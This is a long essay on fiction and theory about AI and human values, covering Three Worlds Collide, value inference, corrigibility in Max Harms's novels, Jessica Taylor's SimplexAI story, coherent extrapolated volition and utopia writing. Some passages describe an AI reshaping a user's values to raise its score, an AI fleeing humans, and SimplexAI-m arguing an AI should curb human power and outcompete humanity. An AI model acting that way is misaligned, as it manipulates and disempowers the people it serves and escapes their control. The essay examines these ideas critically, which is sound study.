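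The Confessor goes on to say that a decent officer could drop the bomb on Hiroshima, but would have broken down long before he cut seventy thousand throats one at a time. Pressing a button, he says, is easy for someone who is sure that it's right. The pilot asks whether he means that they did wrong. The Confessor says no, only that believing it is right is enough to make people do it, whether or not the belief is correct.

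This speech makes it hard to treat the crew's confidence as a reason to agree with them. The engineer's reasons are more persuasive. He grew up on Huygens and is miserable about having destroyed it, and the ship's sensor officer suggests he ask the Confessor to stun him so he won't have to wait for the end. The engineer refuses, because if feeling pain is such a terrible crime, "then the Superhappies are right."

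### The two arguments

The Normal Ending suggests an argument for accepting the change:

1. People will still have art, stories and love after the change, and they will suffer much less.
2. Death is a greater loss than that change.
3. Refusing would mean leaving the Babyeaters' children to die or killing a great many humans.
4. The Superhappies are changing themselves too, and they keep their promises.
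5. So humanity should accept.

The True Ending suggests an argument for destroying Huygens:

1. The change would take away something that matters from everyone who is alive elsewhere and everyone who will be born.
2. That loss is worse than the deaths of fifteen billion people.
3. Destroying Huygens would prevent it, and nothing less drastic would.
4. The Superhappies could still rescue the Babyeaters' children.
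5. A few people may sacrifice billions of others, without asking them, to prevent a loss that large.
6. So the crew should destroy Huygens.

Akon never answers the second argument, because he never thinks of Huygens. He believes humanity can stay as it is only by abandoning the children, so he compares the Superhappies' offer with a different and arguably worse alternative. His crew's silence in the True Ending is harder to excuse. Nobody on board disputes the fifth premise, and the one person who speaks for the victims ends up unconscious.

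The fourth premise bothered a reader who came to the novella later. The crew die to keep the Superhappies from altering humanity, he wrote, but take it for granted that the Superhappies will alter the Babyeaters. He called this a failure of humanity's morals. After rereading the story, he saw more value in transforming the Babyeaters, and both endings seemed less tragic to him. The obvious answer to his original objection is that the Babyeaters' children are dying in agony and human children are not. But anyone who gives that answer accepts that enough suffering can justify remaking a species against its will, and then has to explain why human suffering is not enough.

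### When the sacrifice would be worth it

Suppose that D is the number of deaths at Huygens and q is the chance that the Superhappies find another route to humanity anyway. V is the amount by which an unaltered human future is better than an altered one, measured in lives. If gains and losses simply add up, destroying the star is worth it when

(1 − q) × V > D.

In the True Ending, D is about fifteen billion, and the other two numbers are not given. If there is no other route, the unaltered future has to be better by fifteen billion lives. If the chance of another route is 50%, it has to be better by thirty billion, and if the chance is 90%, by 150 billion.

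One reader thought that a species growing as fast as the Superhappies would probably find humanity again surprisingly soon. Yudkowsky replied that this was exceedingly unlikely. Starlines connect stars without regard to ordinary distance, so nobody could find the way back with a telescope. Another reader worried about what humans would do to themselves, now that they all knew a ship could blow up a star. That danger would also lower V, since an unaltered future is worth less if it may be short.

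V is easier to judge as a loss per person. The table shows what fraction of a life's value each person outside Huygens would have to lose from the change for the two choices to be equal. The populations are invented and include people not yet born.

| People outside Huygens | No other route | 50% chance of another route | 90% chance of another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15% | 30% | 150% |
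| 1 trillion | 1.5% | 3% | 15% |
| 100 trillion | 0.015% | 0.03% | 0.15% |

A figure of 150% means the change would have to be worse than death, which is roughly what the pilot believes. In the bottom row, almost any loss is enough. A loss of 0.015% is like losing four days from an eighty-year life, and it seems mad to kill fifteen billion people to prevent that, however many others would each lose four days.

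A commenter who preferred the Superhappies' offer rejected this kind of multiplication. When someone asked how many humans lived outside Huygens, he said he was fairly sure the number wouldn't matter to him. In his view, doing something bad to two people is less than twice as bad as doing it to one, and the total may approach a limit as the number of people grows. A small loss to trillions might then never be as bad as the deaths at Huygens.

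If a reader thinks the altered life would be as good as the present one, V is zero, and population size makes no difference. If a reader thinks it would be better, V is negative, and every extra person strengthens the case for accepting. So the size of the human future can't settle a disagreement among readers about whether the change is a loss.

One commenter noted that if humanity accepted the offer, the suicides might outnumber the dead of Huygens. If a quarter of all humans killed themselves, as a quarter of Akon's crew did, the suicides would exceed the fifteen billion deaths at Huygens if the total population were above sixty billion. This is a good argument for the True Ending because it applies even if the altered life would be pleasant and good. But it counts against the way the Superhappies make the change as much as against the change itself. A participant in *[SEQ RERUN] Normal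 Ending* wrote that people turn to suicide when they have no acceptable choice, and that the Superhappies should have seen this and left people some options. Another replied that the Superhappies had already shown they were bad at predicting human psychology.

The same arithmetic applies to the evacuation. Delaying the explosion by a little over four hours would have given the planet eight hours to evacuate and saved nearly everyone. If V is 150 billion lives, the delay is worth it as long as it brings less than a 10% chance that the Superhappies arrive in time to stop the crew. If V is 15 trillion, that chance has to be below 0.1%. People who justify the sacrifice by pointing to an enormous future therefore also have to accept that the crew could hardly delay the explosion to let more people escape.

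The Superhappies had said they would spend several weeks on the Babyeaters first, so the crew had no clear evidence that anyone was following them. In the Normal Ending, though, a Superhappy ship follows the humans home almost at once to offer help. One reader thought waiting about half of the eight hours made no sense, because it ran much of the risk and saved few people. Yudkowsky answered that the wait was 3 hours and 41 minutes because a star of that size takes that long to blow up.

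### Readers who preferred the Normal Ending

In his note to *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky wrote that the novella proved "widely popular and widely criticized." Many critics thought the ending he titled "True Ending" was the worse of the two. The *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* page on All The Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of storytelling devices, lists this among the most common reactions to the story. Nobody seems to have counted these reactions, but the 2009 comments contain plenty of examples.

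These readers had different reasons. The commenter who distrusted multiplication said he would refuse the Superhappies' offer if it came as a gift, but he couldn't see how anyone could prefer fifteen billion deaths to it. Another reader would accept the change itself, provided that losing pain didn't damage the rest of the mind and that the infants people ate had never been conscious. A third suspected that people's wish to stay as they are is partly status quo bias. He pointed out that a child of five becomes a very different person by twenty-five, and that nobody treats this as a death.

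When one reader called the True Ending a win for everyone except the Superhappies, a commenter replied that he had forgotten the people at Huygens. Another said he had forgotten human children, who would go on suffering before they were old enough to accept any philosophy that made it worthwhile.

All The Tropes gives the most developed version of the complaint. On its reading, Yudkowsky wanted to show why people would refuse a life of simple pleasure, like that of a rat with a wire in its brain. A person with such a wire gives up friendship, discovery and creation. But the Superhappies have friends, build better ships than humans do, and came to the star because they were curious. John Stuart Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. The page replaces the fool with a satisfied Archimedes and says the dissatisfied Socrates is then hard to defend.

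That is right about the Superhappies, who are plainly not wireheads. The offer to humans is better still, because Akon expects them to keep their art, stories and love. But the comparison leaves out that Socrates would have to be turned into Archimedes by force. He might admire Archimedes' way of life and still object to losing his own. Anyone who finds this objection decisive should also say whether it would justify killing bystanders, because Archimedes isn't proposing to kill Socrates.

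Yudkowsky told readers that the Superhappies' decency was the story's premise. He wrote that they are "as nice as an alien species can possibly get" while still being alien and opposed to human values. He said they were so nice that some readers agreed with them, and wondered how that would turn out in real life. One commenter disagreed that they were nice, arguing that they had no idea how a human brain works and only wanted to stop a display of pain that upset them. Another thought it odd to withhold the word "nice" from people who want to stop helpless victims from suffering.

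### Readers who defended the crew

Some readers sided with the crew because of how the Superhappies made their offer. One called the offer an order, because a species that strong can make humans agree to anything by debate, trickery or force. He added that humans had no way to check whether one ship's crew spoke for its whole species. Another pointed out that people have seldom surrendered to conquerors without a fight, even a hopeless one, and thought this made the True Ending more believable.

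A better argument for refusing came from a commenter who had some sympathy for the deal. He noted that a general policy of compromise might dilute everybody's values until nothing remained. The novella's universe probably holds many more species, and if each merger preserved half of what humans care about, less than 1% would survive seven mergers. On this argument, even someone who finds the Superhappies' terms tolerable has a reason to refuse them, since other species will later bring terms of their own. But another reader, who expected the next species to be less friendly, wanted the Superhappies' technology as soon as possible, since losing some humanity was better than losing all of it.

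One reader who had at first seen nothing wrong with the offer began to change her mind after reading the Normal Ending and Yudkowsky's comments. She now thought she could see what the Superhappies lacked, and wished the story had explained it in more detail. She still would have tried to make a deal, but one that kept more of what matters to humans.

### Complaints about the plot

Other readers objected that the True Ending only works because clever aliens behave stupidly. The Superhappies think much faster than humans, yet they let the ship go home with a weapon that could shut them out. Yudkowsky answered that they are weak at understanding any mind they can't have sex with, and have little experience of lies. Akon also meant what he told them, so there was no lie to detect. As Yudkowsky imagined it, they had no ships near enough to secure Huygens, and they feared that the humans there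 might blow up the star if the ship failed to return. They also don't share the human attachment to making one's own choices, and believed they had offered a good trade.

These answers are consistent with the earlier chapters, but if a species can't foresee that humans might break a bargain in order to keep their own nature, it looks even less fit to redesign them.

When a reader found the seventh part rushed, Yudkowsky agreed and put back some paragraphs he had cut. Another reader doubted that anyone could evacuate a planet in eight hours, and Yudkowsky replied that most colonies lie one jump from Earth and that many ships are always close by. In *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, a reader complained that the Normal Ending never uses the exploding star that earlier chapters had carefully set up, and that the prediction markets disappear. He suspected that Yudkowsky had never given this ending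 his full attention, though Yudkowsky had written it first.

### When readers reject the ending an author prefers

All The Tropes treats the readers' preference as a failure of the story, because an author who wants to make one choice compelling shouldn't make the other more compelling. Whether it is a failure depends on what Yudkowsky was trying to do. The novella does fail as a warning against wireheading, since it has no wireheads in it, but if the aim was to portray decent aliens whose values humans can't accept, making them tempting helps. One commenter thought the split among readers was the most remarkable thing about the story. He wrote that if a fairly similar group of humans could disagree so completely about the endings, real aliens might be far stranger than the ones Yudkowsky had invented.

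The split is more awkward for the theory of ethics that Yudkowsky wanted to illustrate. The Confessor tells Akon that the aliens are not asking the same question as humans, as if all humans were asking the same one. Yet Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about whether to kill fifteen billion people, even though many of them had thought carefully. Some of them may have got the answer wrong, or they may have been asking different questions, and the novella gives no way to tell which.

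Readers disagreed partly about the facts of the story rather than about values. They made different guesses about whether the Superhappies would find another route and whether a mind without pain would still work properly. If Yudkowsky had settled those questions in the text, some readers would probably have changed sides.

The commenters were also unusual in that they read a blog about errors of judgement, and many were used to the idea of improving human bodies and brains. One of them guessed that typical people of the time would be so afraid of alteration that they would choose the True Ending. Readers who disagreed with the author also had more reason to write than those who were satisfied, and a few weeks earlier Yudkowsky had suspected some readers of defending "Failed Utopia #4-2" just to be contrary. A commenter under the epilogue wrote that a good writer can shift people's moral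 beliefs by choosing which dilemmas they consider and in what order, and that he saw no reason to expect Yudkowsky's preferred beliefs to be better than other authors'.

A larger group of readers has since rated *Three Worlds Collide* on Goodreads. It averages 4.16 out of 5 from 1,576 ratings, and 80% of those readers gave it four or five stars. The ratings don't show which ending readers preferred.

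A fairer test would give both endings to people who had never heard of Yudkowsky, and vary which came first and which was labeled "True". It should also include a version in which Huygens is uninhabited. A reader who accepts the Superhappies' offer even in that version must think the altered life is at least as good as ours. A reader who accepts it only when people live at Huygens may agree with the pilot about what humanity would lose, and object only to the killing.

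## Machines that learn values from people

The test with an uninhabited Huygens would use readers' choices to find out what they value. Many AI researchers hope that a machine could likewise learn values by watching people, so that its makers would not have to write the endless wish that the Outcome Pump seemed to need. But a machine that watches people can also influence them, so it may change the values it is meant to learn.

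### Inferring values from behaviour

The machine starts with some hypotheses about what a person values and a probability for each. When the person does something, the machine multiplies each probability by how likely that behaviour would be if the hypothesis were true:

P(values | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values) × P(values).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The machine divides each result by the total of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call the starting probability, P(values), the prior.

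Suppose a guardian machine sees a woman climb a cliff without a rope. It had thought there was a 70% chance that she values safety most, and a 30% chance that she values chosen risk, meaning dangers she has picked for herself. It expects a person of the first kind to make this climb with probability 0.1 and a person of the second kind with probability 0.6. The products are

safety: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
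chosen risk: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

and the new probability that she values chosen risk is 0.18 ÷ (0.07 + 0.18) = 0.72. After one climb, a machine that wants to serve her has a good reason to leave her alone. The overprotective humanoids of "With Folded Hands" never reason like this, because the Prime Directive has already told them what people need.

The figure of 0.1 allows for mistakes, since someone who values safety may misjudge the rock or want to impress a friend. If the machine thinks such mistakes are common and uses 0.4 instead, the same climb raises the probability that she values chosen risk to only 39%, and the machine may decide to stop her next time. If it uses 0.6, she could climb every day for a year and it would learn nothing about her values. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational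 Agents* (2018). An observer can't infer what people want from their behaviour without assuming something about the mistakes they make, and choosing the simplest explanation doesn't remove the problem.

Suppose the guardian tells the woman every morning about climbers who have died, and she starts staying at home. A badly designed machine would count each day at home as evidence that she values safety. A better one would infer nothing about her values from those days, because its stories would keep her at home whatever she valued.

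That corrects the inference, but it doesn't help if the stories really change her. After a year she may value safety most, and a machine that infers this will be right. If its makers score it on how satisfied she is, and it can satisfy a cautious person 95% of the time but a climber only 60%, it will score higher by making her cautious. Better learning won't remove that incentive. The makers could tell it to serve the values she had at the start, but then it would ignore everything she learned afterwards, including any good reason to give up climbing. They would need to specify which changes in a person's values it should accept, as readers of "Failed Utopia #4-2" had to do for Stephen.

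### Years of upbringing

In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), the people have most of the power to change the learners. The learners are digients, digital creatures that live in virtual worlds and know almost nothing at first. A company called Blue Gamma sells them as pets for customers to teach. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains the company's own digients and keeps raising one of them, a copper robot named Jax, for years after the company closes. Derek Brooks, who designed the digients' bodies, raises two more, Marco and Polo.

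The digients learn from praise, food and scratches on the head, and they sometimes learn the wrong thing. Boing Boing (2010) printed a passage in which an owner sees her digient, Natasha, hug another that has fallen over and is crying. The owner praises Natasha lavishly, and Natasha promptly pushes somebody else over, presumably to earn more praise. The cleaning robot that hides dirt under the sofa makes the same kind of mistake, but Natasha has an owner watching who can correct her straight away, while the robot has only a fixed score.

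The digients' values come from their design as well as their upbringing. Blue Gamma's staff breed out resentment among the digients, and its programmers write a "reward map" that determines what a digient can enjoy. When one of them picks up a swear word just before the launch, the company resets them all to an earlier copy, which undoes the lesson more completely than a human parent could. The digients lose three days of memories, including the first time they rolled down a hill.

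Years later the digients are stranded in a virtual world that almost everyone has left, and moving them to a newer one costs more than their owners can raise. A company called Binary Desire will pay if it can sell copies of them as intimate companions, after editing the copies' reward maps so that they enjoy the work. Marco wants to accept. He points out that Blue Gamma made him like everything he likes. Derek answers that Blue Gamma made Marco like food but didn't choose which food, and Marco thinks that is a small difference.

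Marco wouldn't edit his own reward map because he "might make mistake that stop self from fixing mistake." This is an excellent reason for an AI to stay corrigible. It is also a good reason to refuse Binary Desire, since Marco would be no better able to fix its mistakes. He doesn't apply the same reasoning there.

Ana thinks a digient can't agree to such a change until he has some experience of work and love. Derek says he agrees with her, then signs the contract anyway. He is partly trying to protect Ana, who would otherwise take a job that requires a drug patch to make her fond of another company's digients. Chiang doesn't show what happens to the copies of Marco. In the last scene Ana daydreams about Jax as an adult with a job and people he loves. She admits to herself that nothing guarantees it, and tells him to do his homework.

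Teaching the digients also changes the people who do it. Blue Gamma designed the digients to be lovable, and Ana ends up willing to lose her partner for Jax's sake. Nobody deceived her, and she doesn't regret it, but a company with worse motives could use the same method.

Ana believes that if common sense takes a person twenty years to acquire, it will take a digient twenty years too, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible." Language models are strong evidence against this, since they have picked up a great deal of common sense from months of training on text. But the people who wrote that text had to live through what they wrote about, so common sense may still require somebody's experience, even if it doesn't have to be the learner's.

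Ana's argument about what people would owe such a machine has lasted better. She offers the digients to a robot manufacturer, which turns her down because it wants superintelligent products, not superintelligent employees. Jax has learned to think of himself as a person, and Ana can't see how anyone could teach him good judgement without that happening. *Ted Chiang, The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, a LessWrong post recommending the novella, found parts of it implausible but noted that the developers of OpenCog, a real AI project, had once planned to start with virtual pets too.

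### A machine that wants love and a machine that defers

A machine can learn a lot about people without adopting their values. The narrator of Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society* is an artificial mind called Face. shurain's *Review of 'Crystal Society'* says that her goal is to understand all humans and gain their adoration, and that she and several sibling minds control a single robot. She learns from everyone she meets how to win people over. She has the same incentive as the guardian with the climbing stories, because it may be easier to change how people feel than to deserve their love. By the start of the sequel, *Crystal Mentality* (2017), she has hijacked an alien ship and is fleeing to Mars to get away from humans.

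Harms later took nearly the opposite approach. In *Red Heart* (2025), Chen Bai spies for the CIA inside a secret Chinese laboratory, where he discovers Yunna, the world's first artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what a human mind can. He expects a weapon, but Yunna seems to promise a peaceful future. She is corrigible. Her trainers teach her to accept correction, so she doesn't need a finished account of what is good.

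Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has proposed that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. Any other goal would give the AI a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't pursue that goal once it was off. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms told Robert Wiblin that essentially no one had tested the idea, and that there had been no training runs or benchmarks. *Red Heart* therefore shows a design that might work in reality, though a novelist can decide that it works in the story.

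A corrigible guardian would stop telling the climber frightening stories if she asked it to, but if her anxious mother were the one with the right to correct it, it would obey the mother and keep the climber off the cliff. *Book review* (2025) raises this question of whom such an AI should obey. The reviewer found Harms's novel more realistic than *Crystal Society* and thought it gave a decent depiction of corrigibility working well, but wanted much more on that question. The reviewer also saw little justification for the novel's implication that a large number of people may not be able to share influence over the leading AI.

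A machine that any of a thousand people can stop will seldom finish anything, but if only one person can stop it, everyone else has to trust that person. In Max Harms's novel *Red Heart*, Bai worries that China and the United States both see Yunna, an AI, as a mere tool, and he has to choose among the three. According to *A review of Red Heart, the new alignment novel by Max Harms*, the ending avoids the two obvious possibilities, utopia and everyone's death.

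### A model that reasons its way to ethics

In Jessica Taylor's *Moral Reality Check* (2023), a short story she posted on LessWrong as jessicata, a company trains SimplexAI to predict human text, and nobody sets out to teach it values. Derek, an employee, suspects that the model has found a shortcut for predicting people's goals. It can predict small goals, like buying groceries, from larger ones, like being successful. Evolution produced the larger goals, but simulating evolution would take far too much computing. He thinks the model instead predicts them as departures from a perfect ethics, and treats evolution as one cause of those departures.

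Derek's sceptical colleague Janet recognises the method as inverse planning, which means inferring people's goals from what they do. The guardian does the same with the climber, though it doesn't assume a perfect climber exists.

They run a version called SimplexAI-m, in which the concepts for reason and morality have more influence on what it writes. It tells Janet that moral agents follow principles they could want everybody to follow, an idea from Immanuel Kant. It argues that humans constantly break their own principles, so a more moral AI would be right to limit their power. The AI wouldn't need to kill anyone, since AIs could fairly outcompete people for jobs and land, and humanity might die out because people failed to provide for one another.

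Janet finds these arguments frighteningly good. She and Derek train a second version, SimplexAI-c, to criticise the first. It objects that an agent can hold horrible aims consistently, so testing for consistency doesn't rule them out. It adds that driving a population off its land can amount to genocide even if nobody fires a shot. People may also resist an AI that is more moral than they are, because they have to stand up for their own values when they negotiate.

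Janet is relieved until she notices that the objections don't form a theory of their own. Derek had trained the critic to produce criticisms its human judges would rate as helpful, so her relief may only mean that the training worked. Janet says people need to get better at ethics and asks Derek if he wants to go for drinks. The story ends there, before anyone decides what to do about the versions already in use.

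SimplexAI-m's argument is weakest where it moves from predicting people to having authority over them. Navigators can predict where the stars will appear by treating them as fixed to a sphere around the Earth, even though no such sphere exists. A perfect ethics with human errors added could likewise be a convenient way to predict text and still be false. Even if it were true, the model would have to decide which human habits are errors. If a mother feeds her own children first, SimplexAI-m might count that as a mistake, as the guardian might with the climb, but most people would say they value favouring their own family.

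The training of current assistants combines parts of these stories. A model first learns to predict text, as SimplexAI does, and some of that text is fiction about AI. Its makers then train it further, often by having it give two answers to a request and asking a person or another AI model to choose the better one. If an AI model does the choosing, the learner may have no human teacher at that stage. The makers may use many such choices to build a scoring function and train the model to score well, or train it on the choices directly. Smart and colleagues, who reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024, trace this approach to an economic theory that people's choices reveal what they value. Only 29 of the papers gave the number of people who did the rating, and the groups usually had fewer than a hundred members. About half (53%) treated values as fixed, but this figure is very rough because the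 reviewers agreed on that question only 51% of the time. Ana, by contrast, teaches one learner for years and changes her mind about what she wants for him.

### What people want and what they would want

Raters choose according to what they want and know now. One advantage of serving people's present wishes is that they can complain when the machine gets those wishes wrong. But a present wish may rest on a mistake. If a climber asks for help reaching a ledge that she doesn't know is cracked, a machine that simply helps her could get her killed.

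In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were." This is the "extrapolated" volition. It is "coherent" because the AI would act only where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree well enough.

With the ledge, the extrapolation is short and easy to check, since the machine can tell the climber about the crack and she will choose another route. Extrapolation also gives a sensible answer to the problem of the frightening stories, because a better-informed version of the woman would almost certainly say she would not have wanted someone to wear down her courage for a year.

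Longer extrapolations are harder to trust. After a thousand years of thought, the climber might resemble her present self less than her sister does. Her conclusions might also depend on which arguments she heard first. Nobody could ask this future climber anything, because she exists only in the machine's prediction. If the machine predicted her badly, it could do almost anything in her name. Yudkowsky later wrote that he didn't intend the idea for the first advanced AI anyone builds.

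In Taylor's story, the critic uses a similar standard against SimplexAI-m. The critic warns Janet not to assume that she would share SimplexAI-m's views "upon reflection and with more information." This warning seems right, but neither model can show her what she would think instead.

### Humans who serve ants

Extrapolation gets even harder when a superintelligent AI has options that no human has thought of. Conitzer illustrates this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for an academic book on the ethics of AI. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and writes seven short memoirs by the humans who serve them.

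| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | The humans never develop science, and a disease destroys many colonies |
| 2 | Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the ants |
| 3 | Study the world, but help the ants only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
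| 4 | Give the ants information | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| 5 | Take actions that an ant could recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not make a medicine |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that never leave Earth |
| 7 | What the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | They fly some ants at close to the speed of light, so that those ants can watch other colonies develop faster |

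Several of the memoirs correspond to real proposals for AI. The humans in the fourth resemble an AI that may only answer questions, and those in the third could result from training a machine on demonstrations. The second is about a badly chosen reward. In most stories about wishes, such as King Midas's, people can see the mistake as soon as someone explains it, but Conitzer's ants couldn't understand what an anteater farm was even after it had harmed them.

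The seventh memoir is the closest to coherent extrapolated volition. Its narrator, a lowly spaceship engineer, works under a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. The council has given up asking the ants and interprets what little it can observe. Its members disagreed about whether the ants would want the spaceships. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because ants that could understand a spaceship would no longer be much like ants. If the council just maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

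Conitzer concludes that many current ideas about alignment "do not seem up to the task" if AI will be to humans roughly what humans are to ants. He thinks those ideas may work well for less powerful systems, and he doesn't say that alignment is hopeless. He suggests that aligning a superintelligent AI may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy.

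One of those problems is whether there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone wants. If there are, a superintelligent AI might discover and act on them. Conitzer asks whether people would accept the result if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity die out and filling the universe with lizards, which is similar to SimplexAI-m's plan for humanity.

People, unlike ants, can learn from explanations, which is a serious objection to the analogy. Conitzer considers whether humans, given enough effort and help, could follow a superintelligent AI well enough to have a useful say. He is not convinced, partly because people still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But people who know no quantum physics can make sensible decisions about lasers, because they understand what a laser does to an eye or a sheet of steel. Similarly, someone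 who couldn't follow an AI's medical theory could still tell it that she wanted to be well enough to climb. The objection works for options whose results people already know how to care about, but not for options like the ants' spaceships, whose results people couldn't grasp either.

### The case for waiting

Conitzer mentions a long period of reflection as one way to make progress, if people can avoid a race to build superintelligent AI. "The Dark Green Bottle", a parable posted on the EA Forum, argues for such a delay. King Tralburg III hears of two bottles under the desert, each holding a spirit that can grant any wish. His adviser Luren wants to reach them before someone worse does. Another adviser, Sara, warns that if everyone thinks this way, they will all rush, and the winner may make a foolish wish. The king sends patrols to guard the desert so that his own people can search without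 hurrying.

When the king touches the dark green bottle, he sees a queen who wished for her subjects to be happy, and a spirit pulling their faces into permanent smiles. The spirit in the clear bottle pays attention to what people mean. Sara's warning has saved the king from the wrong bottle, and he could now wish safely, but he decides to wait because he would "like to get it right." He hasn't worked out what he wants, so even a spirit or machine that understood people perfectly couldn't help him yet.

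Luren has a point too, because people suffer and die while the king thinks. Suppose a good wish is worth 1 and a bad one is worth nothing, and the king would choose badly 10% of the time if he wished today. Wishing now is worth 0.90 on average. A year's thought would cut the chance of a bad wish to 8%, but the delay would cost 0.5% of the benefit, and there is a 1% chance that a thief would take the bottles and ruin everything. Waiting is then worth

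0.99 × 0.92 × 0.995 = 0.906,

which is slightly better. If the chance of theft is 3%, the result falls to 0.888 and the king should make his wish today. These figures are invented, but with any similar ones the case for waiting depends heavily on whether the patrols can keep rivals out.

The parable makes waiting easier than it would be with AI. The king's patrols seem to work, and he can tell which spirit is safe by touching the glass. AI developers can't stop their rivals from building AI, and they have no test that reveals as much about a machine. The king has also seen roughly where a good wish would lead, because the clear bottle showed him shining cities and a billion people flourishing together, though the parable doesn't describe their daily lives.

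## Why good futures are hard to write

If "The Dark Green Bottle" had followed a woman in one of the king's shining cities through an ordinary day, readers could have asked whether they would change places with her, and some would surely have said no.

Most stories about machine values avoid the risk of depicting a good outcome. "With Folded Hands" only has to convince readers that its humanoid robots are doing something wrong, and people who agree about that can still disagree about what a better machine would do. A story in which the machine succeeds has to show what the machine should aim for, and people who build real machines have to decide the same thing. Someone can know that a household robot shouldn't drug an old man or lock him in, and still not know what it should do for him all afternoon.

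### Three explanations

Plots need conflict, and a good future has little of it. In "Serious Stories" (2009), Yudkowsky noted that writing guides insist on conflict. *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story*, an essay by a professional storyteller, quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that every utopia has been somewhere "you wouldn't actually want to live." If the lack of conflict is the only problem, people could enjoy living in a good future even if stories about it were dull.

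Readers may also dislike any life that is very different from their own. That dislike should fade as they get used to the idea, so it is weak evidence of whether the future is good. More worryingly, people may not know what they want. Better writing wouldn't help then, and an AI that asked people for instructions would get the same vague answers a novelist would get.

The need for conflict only partly explains why good futures are hard to write, because conflict can come from small problems. When Stuart Armstrong, the AI researcher who helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, wrote about the difficulty in *The Challenge of Writing Utopia*, a commenter replied that most sitcoms and soap operas already take place in something like a utopia. Nobody in them is likely to die, and the characters worry about minor inconveniences and small losses of standing. P. G. Wodehouse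 wrote a whole series of comic novels about a rich young man with nothing to do and his much cleverer valet.

A writer can also put the conflict before the utopia. *My Favorite Depiction of Utopia* picks the end of Alexander Wales's *Worth the Candle*, a very long fantasy serial whose readers have followed the characters through years of trouble before they see them happy. The same post lists other stories about utopias or worlds close to one, including "Friendship is Optimal" and "Failed Utopia #4-2". Readers disagree about whether some of these stories are warnings, so finding a good plot is not the only difficulty.

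### Fun Theory

In December 2008 and January 2009, Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts on what he called Fun Theory, asking what people would do if nobody had to work, fall ill or grow old, and whether they would ever run out of things worth doing. By "fun" he meant more than pleasure. He argued that people want to be challenged, to learn new things, to earn their results and to matter to other people. A machine that served such people would sometimes have to hold back, because solving a puzzle for someone denies them the chance to solve it themselves.

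The best-known argument in the series is in *Eutopia is Scary*. ("Eutopia" means a good place, while "utopia" literally means no place.) Yudkowsky imagines Benjamin Franklin arriving in the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. If the next few centuries go well, people from the present should expect to feel the same about the world that results.

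Yudkowsky thinks written utopias fail partly because authors who want to advertise Marxism, or the ideas of Ayn Rand, make their utopias look comfortable and safe, which makes them dull. He quotes George Orwell on the wise horses in *Gulliver's Travels*, who avoid quarrels and passion and seem rather glad to die.

Yudkowsky tried to do better by inventing a world where he would be out of place. Whenever he thought of an idea that was arguably good but offended him, he added it. This world has no science textbooks, and people consider discussing science in public as rude as giving away the end of a film, so that everyone can have the pleasure of discovering things. He had always loved the idea of science as public knowledge, but he began to wonder whether the textbooks really should go. He now suspected that he had designed his earlier, serious proposals, with their clearly lit exit signs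 and volume controls, to reassure people who live in constant danger of death.

He asked his readers to invent shocking improvements of their own. One preferred to keep the textbooks and consult them like video game walkthroughs, when he got stuck. He said he would still look up a cure for cancer, since some things are worth a little cheating. That is a serious objection to the world without textbooks, because patients would go without a cure so that everybody else could have fun.

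### Telling a good shock from a bad one

Yudkowsky acknowledges that many terrible futures would also shock us, and he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non sequiturs. He writes that most possible changes make things worse and only a few are uncomfortable because they make things better.

Some invented numbers show how little shock proves. Suppose that one large change in a hundred would improve the world, and that 90% of the good changes and 80% of the bad ones would shock a reader today. The chance that a shocking change is good is

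(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8) = 0.011,

or about 1.1%. For a change that shocks nobody, the chance is about 0.5%. Comfort is therefore a slightly bad sign, but shock is hardly a good one.

Yudkowsky's own change of heart is also weak evidence that his invented world is good. He found it so seductive that he had to work to resist it, but an author who spends weeks making a world attractive may well end up attracted to it whether or not it is good.

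A more useful test would be whether the visitor could come to accept the change for reasons he already holds. Franklin lost a four-year-old son to smallpox and regretted for the rest of his life not having the boy inoculated. Anyone could explain to him why a world without smallpox is better, whatever he thought of its clothes and manners. The World Controller in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) has no such reason to give his visitor, the Savage. He offers comfort, which the Savage has already said he doesn't want.

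But this test is too strict, because it rejects any future that is better because people's values have improved. A sixteenth-century crowd that enjoyed watching a cat burn might hold no belief that would persuade it to stop. We would have to rely on the judgment of the people who live with such changes, and their approval means something only if they can see the alternatives and are able to leave.

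### A survey of utopias

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked for social scientists who study which good futures people like. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he writes that he found only Utopian Studies, a small field that grew out of literary criticism. He went to its annual meeting, where much of the talk was about dystopias and people often told him they had come because the conference was close by.

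Karnofsky then took the most appealing utopias he could find, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate them through Positly, a service that recruits participants online. All of them averaged below 4 out of 5. The highest-rated was a world where people may do anything that doesn't interfere with someone else's life, and where technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want. He hadn't expected it to win, because most of the participants were on the political left. A utopia he had written around government was rated very poorly.

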